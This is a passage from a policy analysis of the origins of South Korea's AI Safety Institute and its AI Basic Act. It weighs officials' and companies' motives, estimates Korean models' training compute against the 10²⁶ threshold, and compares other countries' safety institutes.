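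Lee Hae-min, a former Google employee from a smaller opposition party, proposed the term "high-impact AI". In Asia Economy's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI'*, she explained that the older term made people think about those who make or use a system and forget others it affects. Her example was a celebrity whose voice a company had used to train a voice model. Because she was describing her own proposal, her account is better evidence of the term's origin than any resemblance to Canadian or European wording, although she gave it only after the committee had adopted the term. Her example fits the Act badly because voice cloning is not one of the listed areas. She also conceded that the old and new terms covered much the same industries.

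Lee wanted a law somewhere between the European and American approaches and thought that South Korea was about three years behind. When asked why the bill banned nothing, she said that "you cannot regulate imagination". She believed that regulation should above all help the AI industry grow, as traffic lights had helped the car industry. She seems to have shared the ministry's priorities, since she belonged to the opposition and had no need to defend them.

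When the Judiciary Committee debated the text in December, members worried about the state as well as companies. Kim Yong-min objected to the defence exemption and so suggested including military AI in the high-impact category, The Asia Business Daily reported. No one in that debate or the reported hearing argued for the Act on the grounds that a powerful model might cause a catastrophe.

### The institute's first director

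Kim Myung-joo came closest to stating the credentials argument outright. At the opening on 27 November, he told reporters that the institute would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency" and would make sure that Korean AI companies met no obstacles abroad. Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Institute Director* reports that he also hoped the AI Basic Act would pass and be compatible with the EU's law. Asia Economy's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* reports that in his speech he offered to help companies reduce the risks that hindered their global competitiveness.

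The institute's brief went beyond exports to cover technical faults, misuse and loss of control. Loss of control included superintelligence and AI that copies itself, so catastrophe was among the official concerns. However, the government had already set aside funds for a different concern, countering deepfakes in 2025, and Kim said that the institute would evaluate AI safety in that area.

Kim had good reasons to reassure companies. The institute could not require them to hand over a model for testing, so it depended on their goodwill. It opened with eight people from ETRI, while the British institute had about 130, some with salaries of up to 200 million won. Kim's remarks are good evidence of what the institute was offering companies by November. They can't show why Yoon announced it in May, because Kim took the job six months after ministers had decided to create the institute.

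### What the large companies signed and published

On the first day of the summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists two Korean companies among them, Naver and Samsung Electronics. Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models and at what level it would consider them intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

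The release says the British and Korean governments "secured" these promises. It also quotes thirteen of the sixteen companies, but not Naver, Samsung or the French company Mistral AI. If Naver and Samsung had been pressing the government for safety institutions, the release was an excellent opportunity to say so, though their press offices may simply have been slow to send a comment.

Naver published its framework on 17 June, well before the deadline of early 2025. Chung Jeom-sig introduced his bill on the same day. The company named two risks, misuse and "severe disempowerment of the human species", meaning that people lose influence over AI. Naver said it would assess its most capable systems every three months, and again if their capabilities grew more than sixfold. It would give only qualified users access to systems for special purposes such as developing biochemical materials. Naver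 would withhold any system that needed extensive safeguards until the company had reduced the risks.

Naver described catastrophe more vividly than anyone else in the Korean debate, yet it presented the framework as part of a sales plan. It was marketing "sovereign AI", models that other countries could build with Naver to suit their own languages and cultures, and it promised to work with foreign governments on the risks particular to each country. A customer worried about depending on American or Chinese technology might well want to see such a framework. This is good evidence that one large company valued safety credentials, but Naver produced this one by itself, five months before the institute opened.

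Samsung took much longer. Samsung Electronics' *AI Ethics* reports that the company announced its framework around the Paris summit in February 2025, to fulfil the separate Seoul AI Business Pledge. Its five-page *AI Safety Framework* deals with AI that runs on phones and other consumer devices. It covers privacy, bias, toxic output and attacks by hackers, with tests before release and again after repairs. It does not define an intolerable risk or say when Samsung would stop developing a model, although the signatories had promised both in Seoul. Samsung probably left these out because it sells devices and did not think of itself as a frontier developer.

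Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) builds on the misuse risks in the first version and organises them around services such as shopping assistants. It no longer includes loss of control as a category, but it does include high-impact AI, a category from the Act. The law therefore seems to have eventually influenced Naver's framework more than the reverse.

### What the industry asked for

Companies complained when the old AI bill expired in May 2024. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Dangun Law Repeal Bills Also Fail* reports fears in the industry that Korean AI would fall behind without a long-term development plan. One person in the industry wanted a legal basis for selling AI services, because a company could go under if later rules forced it to shut a service down. Asia Economy's *Farewell 21st National Assembly* lists the bill, along with tax credits for chip factories, among the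 "industrial promotion bills" that had lapsed.

Companies wanted the state support that the bill offered, and they wanted to know the rules before they invested. Their interest in the bill was not a demand for safety institutions. It followed the principle of "allow first, regulate later", and the version that the subcommittee merged in 2023 contained neither an institute nor a frontier duty.

By August, Ha Jung-woo, Naver's head of AI, had advised the government and the Assembly to concentrate on narrower laws that would promote the industry and educate users, instead of spending time and energy on a comprehensive AI law. He argued that other countries were catching up with support packages worth billions of dollars (MLex, *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says*, 2024). At the September hearing, Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG's AI research institute, accepted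 a general law but wanted only minimal standards, which the Assembly could amend as discussion continued.

After the Act passed, the industry mainly asked for more time. In February 2025, the chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association asked a parliamentary hearing for a grace period of two to three years on regulation, according to Asia Economy's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. By April he wanted to postpone the Act for three years, as Asia Economy's *K-Internet Chairman Calls for Postponement of AI Basic Act Regulations* reports.

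These statements are evidence against the idea that companies wanted the Act as a credential. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ha, Naver's head of AI, had a 10% chance of publicly advising against the law if Naver wanted it as a credential, and a 40% chance if Naver merely tolerated it. His interview is then four times as likely if Naver merely tolerated the law, which is about 6 decibels of evidence for that explanation. The ratio would be smaller if Ha was giving a personal opinion. His advice also concerned a comprehensive law, so it doesn't show whether Naver wanted an institute.

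### The campaigners' case

Civil-society groups wanted safety rules more than anyone else did, and for reasons that officials seldom gave. On 20 May 2024, the day before the summit, six groups asked the Korean government for a law with real force. Minbyun's *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites the EU's AI Act and an American government order with practical effect. The groups treated foreign law as a standard that South Korea was failing to meet. They also called for international rules so that companies could not evade regulation.

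In October the four groups that reviewed the AI bills listed harms that had already happened. KB Kookmin Bank had dismissed 240 call-centre workers at once in December 2023 after it introduced an AI service. A month earlier an industrial robot had mistaken a worker for a box and crushed him to death. The groups wrote that public bodies were rushing to adopt generative AI after the president told officials to use ChatGPT. They also feared discrimination by systems whose decisions nobody could explain.

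The groups did not trust the science ministry to deal with any of this. They thought it leaned towards promoting the industry and had shown neither expertise nor interest in safety and human rights. The ministry had argued for minimal regulation because AI was still at an early stage, and had said that penalties would require a social consensus. The groups asked why the bill's other clauses didn't require one. The ministry's record gives their criticism a fair amount of support, since Kang and Yoo both presented light regulation as a virtue.

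The groups still supported a safety institute even though they expected the ministry they distrusted to run it, which makes their support credible. Their support also shows how little resistance the institute faced. Companies could hope for help with foreign customers, campaigners could hope for independent expertise, and nobody had to obey the institute. When a measure has so few opponents, a modest reason such as an approaching summit may be enough to bring it about.

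The campaigners had less success with the law. Both main parties backed the Act, describing it as cooperation for people's livelihoods, and only civil-society organisations criticised it, according to APC. Jinbonet (2025), a digital rights group that had helped write the October opinion, later objected to the Act's weak penalties, defence exemption and lack of banned uses.

### Evidence of public alarm

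The science ministry had asked the public about digital change before the summit. Its early 2024 guide to the Digital Bill of Rights includes a review of public attitudes and of the government's response to digital issues. But the review covered digital issues in general, and a single measurement before the summit cannot show whether fear of AI rose during the year. Testing the public-alarm explanation properly would require asking the same question about AI risk at two points, for example in early 2024 and again that autumn.

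The officials and legislators also did not cite opinion polls in the remarks reported here. Lee Jong-ho spoke of "our anxiety" without saying whose it was. Deepfakes were the danger that officials named most often, from Yoon's opening speech to the institute's first evaluations, and public concern could explain that emphasis. It is less likely to explain a duty that depends on training compute, because no one seems to have publicly defended that duty as a remedy for fake images.

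### Sorting the reasons

| Reason | Who gave it | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe or loss of control | Naver; the institute, in its brief | Ambition or emulation |
| Misuse, especially deepfakes | Yoon, Lee Jong-ho, Naver, Kim Myung-joo | Public alarm |
| Rights and discrimination | Campaigners; Lee Hae-min on affected people | Emulation of the EU, in part |
| Trust in AI at home | Lee Jong-ho, Yoo Sang-im | Public alarm or ambition |
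| Access to foreign markets | Han Duck-soo, Naver, Kim Myung-joo | Champions: credentials |
| Certainty for investors | Ministry's experts, companies, Kwon Chil-seung, Yoo Sang-im | Champions: tolerance |
| National standing | Yoon, Kang Do-hyun, Yoo Sang-im | Ambition |
| A promise made at the summit | Kang Do-hyun | Hosting |

Only two of those listed here cited catastrophe, the danger that frontier rules exist to prevent, and neither is a minister or legislator. Lee Jong-ho co-chaired the meeting that adopted the ministerial statement, which has passages on weapons and on AI that evades oversight, so he evidently had no objection to the argument. But he did not use it when he spoke to Koreans about the institute. This makes it more likely that drafters took the frontier duty from a text they had read than that they were responding to a fear politicians were expressing.

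Counting how many people gave each reason would be misleading, because some reasons are easy to give whatever the motive. Almost any Korean minister would have said that AI policy would raise the country's standing, so such a statement is little evidence that this was the motive (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Yoon's digital diplomacy is stronger evidence, since he began it before there was a summit to promote. Kang's reference to the leaders' agreement also deserves some weight, because he cited the agreement only as a reason for the institute. If he had merely been promoting the summit, he could as easily have credited the summit with the law too.

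### Whether companies caused the institutions

There is no record of a Korean company requesting a safety institute before Yoon announced one. Lee Jong-ho had raised the idea in November 2023 after hearing the British and American plans, and the companies signed their safety commitments on the day of Yoon's speech. Naver was interested in credentials, but this became visible only in June. On this evidence, the credentials version of the champions explanation fails, because it predicted that companies would ask for an institute first.

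Companies had more influence on what the institutions could do. Bae asked for minimal standards, and the Assembly left much of the detail to the enforcement decree. Before the Act passed, companies and others attacked the ministry's power to investigate, and Yoo then promised to use it sparingly. The institute opened with twenty-four partner organisations and a director who talked about exports. Some of this might have happened without lobbying, because the ministry had favoured light regulation for years and may have agreed with the companies.

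The main gap in the evidence is what was said in private. The Korean government must have spoken to Naver and Samsung before 21 May to obtain their signatures, and either company could have asked for a national institute then. A record of such a request would make the credentials explanation for the institute credible again. It would support that explanation less for the Act, since Naver's head of AI was still arguing against a comprehensive law in August.

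## Korean models and the frontier threshold

Korean companies did not ask for the frontier duty, but the government could have wanted it for models it expected them to build. Outsiders can test this version of the ambition explanation because developers often publish enough about a model to estimate the size of its training run. If the explanation is right, we would expect that in 2024 a Korean developer was approaching the threshold or the government was paying for a run that would reach it.

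### The decree's three conditions

The Assembly left the size of the threshold to the enforcement decree. According to ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026), a system falls under the duty only if it meets three conditions at once:

- Its cumulative training compute is at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It uses the most advanced AI technology.
- It raises concern about broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights.

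The first condition is a number, but the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets no figure for the other two, which are matters of judgement. A model can therefore pass 10²⁶ operations and still have no obligations. Many summaries leave this out. The law firm Cooley's, for example, mentions only the compute figure.

Another common mistake is to call the threshold a speed. In an English translation of the ministry's press release, the main text refers to 10²⁶ operations "per second", while the attachment correctly gives a total. The translator may have introduced the error. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because "FLOPs" is the plural of floating-point operation, while "FLOPS" usually means floating-point operations per second. Nvidia's B200, a leading AI chip, performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at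 the precision common in training, so no developer would reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations per second, which would take more than 40 billion of these chips running at once.

When the Act took effect in January 2026, the government believed that no existing model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria, Asia News Network reported. This is surprising for foreign models, because the research group Epoch AI had estimated that two American models, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, each took several times 10²⁶ operations to train. If those estimates are roughly right, the government's view must have rested on the other two conditions or on the fact that companies seldom publish their compute. Either way, officials have considerable discretion over who must comply.

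Officials still presented the frontier duty as a world first, although the EU's duties for the largest general-purpose models had applied since August 2025 and the ministry had listed the EU's threshold in its own press release. The claim fits the version of the ambition explanation in which the government mainly wanted recognition. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) reports that domestic critics found the scope of the safety duties far too narrow, while industry complained that regulation would damage competitiveness.

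### How much compute Korean models used

In the usual estimate of training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, the six comes from two steps. To predict each token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more operations. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

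6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations,

or roughly a thirty-fifth of the threshold.

Many newer models use a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which much of the network is split into parts called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. The compute estimate for these models should count only the *active* parameters, the ones each token uses, because the others do no arithmetic for that token. K-EXAONE, a model from LG AI Research, has 236 billion parameters but uses 23 billion per token. Multiplying by the full 236 billion would overestimate its compute tenfold and wrongly place it above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

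The next table applies the formula to four Korean models, using figures from the developers' technical reports and model descriptions. The last three are entries from the first round of the government's national model project.

| Model | Developer | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 | LG AI Research | December 2024 | 32 billion (all) | 6.5 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | About 1/80 |
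| K-EXAONE | LG AI Research | Around January 2026 | 23 of 236 billion | 11 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | About 1/65 |
| A.X K1 | SK Telecom | Around January 2026 | 33 of 519 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | About 1/50 |
| Solar Open | Upstage | Around January 2026 | 12 of 102 billion | 19.7 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | About 1/70 |

EXAONE 3.5 matters most for explaining the Act, because LG released it in the month of the Assembly's vote. At that time, one of the country's best-equipped developers was using one-eightieth of the training compute that the ministry later chose as its threshold, 10²⁶. A year later, the largest of the three project models still used only one-fiftieth of that amount. LG had increased its compute by only about a fifth, so it was not on course to reach the threshold, though K-EXAONE may still be much better than its predecessor because better data and design can improve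 a model without more compute.

These estimates leave out later stages of training, in which developers refine a model with examples and rewards. Even if those stages doubled the total, A.X K1 would reach only a twenty-fifth of the threshold, and no plausible correction would bring any of these models close to it.

### From "top three" to a national model project

Making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers became government policy in the spring of 2024. The 2019 strategy had set a target of third place in digital competitiveness, which is a broader and easier goal. The science ministry launched its AI strategy council in April 2024 with the top-three AI goal as its slogan, and President Yoon repeated it at the first meeting of the National AI Committee that September.

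After the Constitutional Court removed Yoon, Lee Jae Myung won the presidency in June 2025, and his government renamed the committee but kept the "top three" goal. The Ministry of Science and ICT's action plan of February 2026 traces its "top three" vision to the new committee's launch on 8 September 2025. *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (Haggard, 2026) reports that Lee, in San Francisco in July 2026, set out to make South Korea an AI power second only to the United States and China. The ambition explanation predicted that the goal would survive a change of government.

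A serious attempt to build the models came after the slogan. The government's "independent AI foundation model" project supports Korean teams that train large models from scratch instead of adapting foreign ones. In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026. It had found that Naver's entry, which used a component from the Chinese company Alibaba, was not independent enough. A start-up, Motif Technologies, then joined the remaining three teams.

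The second round ended on 18 August 2026 with an odd result. The ministry had asked the testing company Artificial Analysis to score the four models on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and practical work. 서 (2026), in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'*, gives the scores:

| Team | Model | Index score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
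| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |

The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points. Another 15 came from a state agency's tests, 35 from outside experts and 25 from users. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개* (서, 2026) reports that LG came last on the index but first with both the experts and the general public. Motif lost points on usability. Some people suspected that a team had tuned its model to the published tests, but Artificial Analysis found no sign of systematic memorisation, and the ministry did not change the scores.

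The government wanted products that Korean companies and offices would use, as well as a frontier model. If it had cared only about reaching the frontier, it would probably have kept the model with the highest index score. Safety was one of seven subjects in the state agency's tests, so if the subjects counted equally, it was worth about two points out of 100 in the overall score. Experts may have considered safety elsewhere in their marks, but it was clearly not a main criterion for choosing who should build the national model.

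### What the government's chips could train

Each of the three remaining teams was to receive about 1,000 advanced chips for the second half of 2026. The chips are B200s, according to *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지* (안, 2026). *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026) reports an official's estimate that renting them for six months would cost about 40 billion won per team, or 120 billion won in all.

From this we can work out how large a model the subsidy could produce. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data or for each other, and 40% of their top speed is a reasonable assumption for useful work. Six months is about 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, so one team's allocation could perform

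1,000 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (1.6 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is about a seventh of the Korean threshold, and it assumes that the team spends all six months on a single run. Teams also need chips for experiments and failed runs, but they can add chips of their own and use lower-precision arithmetic, which is faster. Allowing for all of this, a Korean model above 10²⁶ was possible in 2026 only if a company supplied several times as much computing power as the government did.

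A total of 1.4 × 10²⁵ is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so under that threshold a team might have come under the frontier duty by making full use of its government chips. When the ministry drafted the decree, it cited both the EU figure and the American standard of 10²⁶, along with a Californian law that also uses 10²⁶, and it chose the higher figure. It explained its choice by pointing to foreign rules, such as the American standard, and to advances in AI technology. But the ministry was also paying for the models, and the threshold it chose was high enough to keep them below it for some time.

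### The turn to frontier AI in 2026

At his first press conference as standing vice chairman of the presidential AI council, on 31 August 2026, Ha Jung-woo warned that South Korea had to keep building its own frontier models because foreign governments might cut off access to models from their countries. Two years earlier, as Naver's head of AI, he had advised against a comprehensive AI law. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reports that Ha pointed to an American export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June and said such controls could return at any time. He feared that countries with poorer access to the best models could fall behind, and he questioned whether the national model project could close the gap in its present form.

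Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon, who led LG's AI research institute before joining the government, made a similar argument. He wrote on 30 September that officials did not have enough chips to give out when they planned the project. *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다"* (서, 2026) also reports his complaint that many Korean workplaces were using Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He wanted the existing project to produce models that industry would choose, and a new one to build frontier AI as a "national strategic asset".

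Two days later, the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said the government had budgeted about 4.7 trillion won (roughly $3.2 billion) to invest in frontier AI and wanted private investors to match it. *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것"* (안, 2026) reports him saying that 1,000 chips per team could not keep a developer close to the frontier, and that experts and companies had agreed on concentrating resources. He thought it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and hoped for something close to the best Chinese models. *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편* (Electronic Times, 2026) describes a higher goal of overtaking the open models from Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The ministry had not yet decided who would run the project or how to select them. The older project continues, and a third evaluation in February 2027 will choose its last two teams, according to *독파모 끝까지 간다* (ZDNet Korea, 2026).

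This much money puts the Korean threshold of 10²⁶ operations within reach. At the official's rental estimate, that much computing would cost about 280 billion won, which is seven times one team's allocation but only 6% of the government's share alone. The estimate covers only the final run, and salaries, data and experiments cost a great deal more, but the cost of chips would no longer rule out reaching the threshold. The action plan of February 2026 also requires the ministry to secure at least 50,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028. If all of them were B200s working on one model, they could reach 10²⁶ operations in less than four weeks.

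### Which came first

The answer depends on which ambition is meant. The table puts the main steps in order.

| Date | Ambition | Safety institutions |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | | Britain names South Korea as a summit host; the minister promises to study an institute |
| April 2024 | "Top three" council and AI-Semiconductor Initiative | |
| May–June 2024 | | Yoon announces the institute; Chung's bill includes the frontier duty |
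| September 2024 | First meeting of the National AI Committee | |
| November–December 2024 | | The institute opens and the Act passes |
| August 2025 | National model project selects five teams | |
| January 2026 | First round ends | The Act and the threshold take effect |
| October 2026 | Plan for a 4.7 trillion won frontier project | |

South Korea wanted a high rank before it had the institute or the Act, so the recognition version passes its hoop test, but only narrowly. Officials were already considering an institute five months before they adopted the slogan, and a country can want to be in the top three without passing a law on training compute. The version in which South Korea needed safety institutions for its own frontier models reverses the order of events. In 2024 it had no such models and no project large enough to produce them, and the plan that might pay for one came 22 months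 after the vote.

Officials may already have been planning a much larger project in 2024 and waiting for money and chips. Bae's account of the shortage fits that. But the reasons he and Ha gave in 2026 were an export control from that summer and the spread of Chinese models, neither of which can have influenced legislators in 2024.

### A cheap duty or an early one

Korean models were far below the threshold, which suggests that the duty was easy to adopt. Legislators could give South Korea a frontier rule like those of the EU and the United States without requiring any Korean company to do anything. Companies couldn't be sure of this in June 2024 because Chung's bill left the threshold blank, but they could look up the foreign figures. LG's best model of December 2024 was below even the EU's threshold by a factor of eight.

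The light burden on Korean developers explains why nobody fought the duty, but not why anyone proposed it. Wanting to copy a respected foreign rule would be enough of a motive. The duty also covers foreign systems, so the first developers to face a real burden would probably be American, and they had no votes in the Assembly.

South Korea may instead have been preparing for future models. A threshold above every existing Korean model is not evidence against this, because lawmakers write such rules for the next generation. No known model had reached 10²⁶ operations when President Biden chose that figure in 2023, and few people concluded that his order was merely symbolic. It makes sense to settle the duties before a company has spent heavily on a model and has strong reason to resist them.

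If South Korea was preparing for frontier models, though, there should be other evidence of it, especially people and methods for testing the models when they arrive. The action plan provides some evidence, since it calls for a system of regular checks on South Korea's own AI models by the end of 2026, although it lists this under cybersecurity. But Haggard, who is sympathetic to the government's plans, writes that South Korea has yet to build the capacity to evaluate how its new public chatbots and agents affect hiring, credit and public services. A state well prepared for frontier models would probably find this easier than testing for weapons or loss of control, though the tasks are different.

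By 2026 Minister Bae was presenting speed and safety as parts of one policy. In September the head of Anthropic proposed slowing frontier development so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"* (안, 2026) reports Bae's reply that South Korea had no room to slow down but needed brakes that worked. He listed preparations under the AI Basic Act alongside the model projects. Some legislators doubted that the existing law was enough. Kim Sung-won, whose June 2024 bill had no frontier rule, proposed in August 2026 that the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026) reports the argument behind the new bill, that powerful new models had made such threats real and the Act had too little to deal with them.

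The evidence from 2024 better fits the reading that the duty was easy to adopt because no Korean model would meet the threshold. This reading doesn't require a hidden plan for a Korean frontier model, and it explains why companies that complained about much else didn't object to the duty. The alternative, that the duty was written to prepare for larger Korean models, describes what it could become. This judgement would change if a 2024 memo showed officials forecasting a Korean training run above 10²⁶ operations, or if there were evidence that Chung's drafters had asked LG or Naver how large their next models would be. If the new project does produce a model of that size, the science ministry will have to decide whether a system it paid for also meets the other two conditions.

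## Comparison with other countries

South Korea's record alone is not enough to tell whether it would have opened an institute or passed legal duties for frontier models without the summit. Other countries did only some of these things, so they offer a useful comparison. If hosting a summit leads governments to found institutes, hosts should have them and similar countries that did not host should mostly lack them. If governments regulate frontier models because they have companies that build them, the countries with those companies should be the ones with such duties.

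### Eight countries

The comparison needs a measure of which countries have a leading AI developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts a country as having one if a developer headquartered there has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to outside estimates. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada fall below that threshold. The paper also counts Britain as having no such developer, presumably because London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company.

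| Country | AI summit hosted | Institute announced | Institute opened | Leading developer | Binding frontier duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1–2 November 2023 | 26 October 2023 | 2 November 2023 | No | No |
| United States | None | 1 November 2023 | December 2023 | Yes, several | California only |
| Japan | None | December 2023 | 14 February 2024 | No | No |
| Canada | None | April 2024 | 12 November 2024 | No | No |
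| South Korea | 21–22 May 2024 | 21 May 2024 | 27 November 2024 | No | Yes |
| Singapore | None | May 2024 | May 2024 | No | No |
| France | February 2025 | January 2025 | Early 2025 | No | Through EU law |
| India | February 2026 | January 2025 | 2025 | No | No |

Dates given only to the month or year are less certain than the others, especially for Singapore, France and India. But the order is consistent with Maeil Business Newspaper's *Korea officially launches AI Safety Institute*, which describes the Korean institute as the sixth in the world.

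Four of the eight countries founded institutes without hosting one of these summits, so hosting is not necessary. All four hosts have an institute, so hosting may be sufficient, but the timing fits only three of them well. Britain, South Korea and France each announced an institute within about two weeks of their own summits. Sunak announced the British institute six days before the Bletchley summit (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*), and it launched on the summit's closing day (UK Government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). India announced its institute more than a year before its own summit, but it was about to co-chair the Paris summit, which may have influenced the date.

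This timing looks less unusual when compared with that of countries that attended the summits as guests. The United States announced its institute at the Bletchley summit on 1 November 2023, according to ANSI's *NIST Issues Call for Participants in New AI Safety Consortium* (2023), and 유 and colleagues date its opening to the following month. Singapore's institute dates from the month of the Seoul summit. Summits evidently give visiting ministers, as well as hosts, an occasion to make announcements.

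Canada is the closest available comparison for what South Korea might have done without a summit to prepare. The Logic, a Canadian news site, reports that at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, innovation minister François-Philippe Champagne first showed interest in an AI safety institute. His Korean counterpart promised to study one the same month. Both countries opened their institutes a year later, which makes it more likely that South Korea would have had one by about 2025 even if another country had hosted the summit.

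Canada also had domestic reasons for creating its institute. The Canadian government says the country has 10% of the world's top-tier AI researchers, and the institute was one item in a 2.4 billion Canadian dollar package for AI (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). This fits the ambition explanation, which predicts that safety measures will appear in the same plan as money for industry. South Korea's plan of April 2024 included no institute, so its decision to create one depended more on something that happened in May.

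The comparison also weakens the argument that South Korea opened its institute six months after announcing it because it was under pressure as a summit host. Canada took about seven months without that pressure, and Japan took about two. Japan placed its institute inside an existing public body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, much as South Korea used ETRI.

### The international network of institutes

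The network's first meeting, in San Francisco in late November 2024, gave South Korea and other governments a date to work towards. Canada launched its institute on 12 November and mentioned the meeting in its announcement. South Korea appointed its institute's director the same day. Of the two countries, only South Korea had hosted a summit, so the San Francisco meeting explains their autumn timetables better than hosting does.

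A government could join without an institute. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. France took part before it had an institute, and Kenya is a member although Schwab and colleagues do not count it among the jurisdictions with an evaluation body. India has an institute but is not on the list. South Korea could therefore probably have sent officials from an existing agency, but its president had promised the other leaders an institute, so arriving without one would have been awkward.

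The network has lasted, though under another name. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The American body hosted that meeting in San Diego, as its parent agency, NIST, reports, even though President Trump had revoked the Biden order that led to its creation. The members met again in Seoul in 2026, on the margins of a machine-learning conference, and completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators. According to UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers:

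- setting the aim of a test and choosing benchmarks to match;
- making the results of different tests comparable;
- drawing out what a model can really do;
- logging tests and finding errors in them.

Under the emulation explanation, copied institutions should weaken once the original loses prestige. The network did drop "safety" from its name, but its members kept meeting. Shared technical work may give them a reason to stay that has little to do with the original's prestige.

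### Hosts and comparable non-hosts

Every country in the first table has an institute, but a fair test of why governments set them up must include countries without one. Schwab and colleagues studied the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, all without a frontier developer by their measure. Eleven of the twenty have a body with a mandate to evaluate AI: the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland.

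The study also scores nearly all the countries for general economic influence, based on population, income per head, foreign investment, and investment in and use of AI. All four summit hosts rank in the top ten. The next table separates the non-hosts in the top ten from the rest.

| | Has an evaluation body | Has none |
|---|---|---|
| Summit hosts | 4 | 0 |
| Non-hosts among the ten most influential economies | 5 | 1 |
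| Other non-hosts | 2 | 8 |

Seven of the sixteen non-hosts have an evaluation body. If hosting made no difference and each host had the same chance, all four would have one only about 4% of the time:

(7/16)⁴ ≈ 0.04

That looks like good evidence for hosting, until the comparison is limited to non-hosts of similar economic weight. Five of those six have a body, the exception being the United Arab Emirates. At that rate, four hosts out of four is close to an even bet:

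(5/6)⁴ ≈ 0.48

These calculations treat the countries as independent, but they were watching and copying one another. Six countries are also too few to give a reliable rate. Still, hosting adds little to what a country's economic weight already predicts. The study's overall ranking would have been a worse basis for this comparison because it counts founding a safety institute and taking part in summits in a country's favor.

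The effect of hosting is even harder to isolate because governments that volunteer to host an AI summit are likely to care about AI policy already. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce had been at work for four months before the government turned it into an institute, and President Yoon had been campaigning for international digital rules since 2022. In both countries, this earlier interest could have led to both the summit and the institute. The effect of hosting is a little easier to separate from earlier interest in South Korea than in Britain, because there is no sign that South Korea had planned an institute before it agreed to host.

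Taking part in the first summit matches which jurisdictions have an evaluation body about as well as hosting does. All eleven jurisdictions with such a body signed the Bletchley Declaration, while Peru, South Africa and Taiwan did not sign and have none. But Brazil, Chile, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates also signed and have none. Attending Bletchley may have introduced officials to the idea, and the richer governments were then more likely to act on it.

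### How much of the law binds

Schwab and colleagues mainly asked what governments without frontier developers require of general-purpose AI. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning uses or capabilities and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They worked from the original texts and recorded where a full search found nothing. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

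The 101 documents reviewed contain 382 provisions, but only 85, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea 8. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. Most governments deal with the same subjects but leave compliance voluntary.

The evaluation bodies have even less power. Of the eleven, only the European AI Office can enforce its findings. The ten national institutes can only test and advise, and companies volunteered many of the models they test.

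None of the ten national institutes, including those in countries that never hosted a summit, can compel a company to hand over a model. The Korean institute's lack of this power is therefore almost no evidence that the government wanted something to announce, or that companies bargained the institute down. It is consistent with the government having copied the standard design.

### The Korean entries

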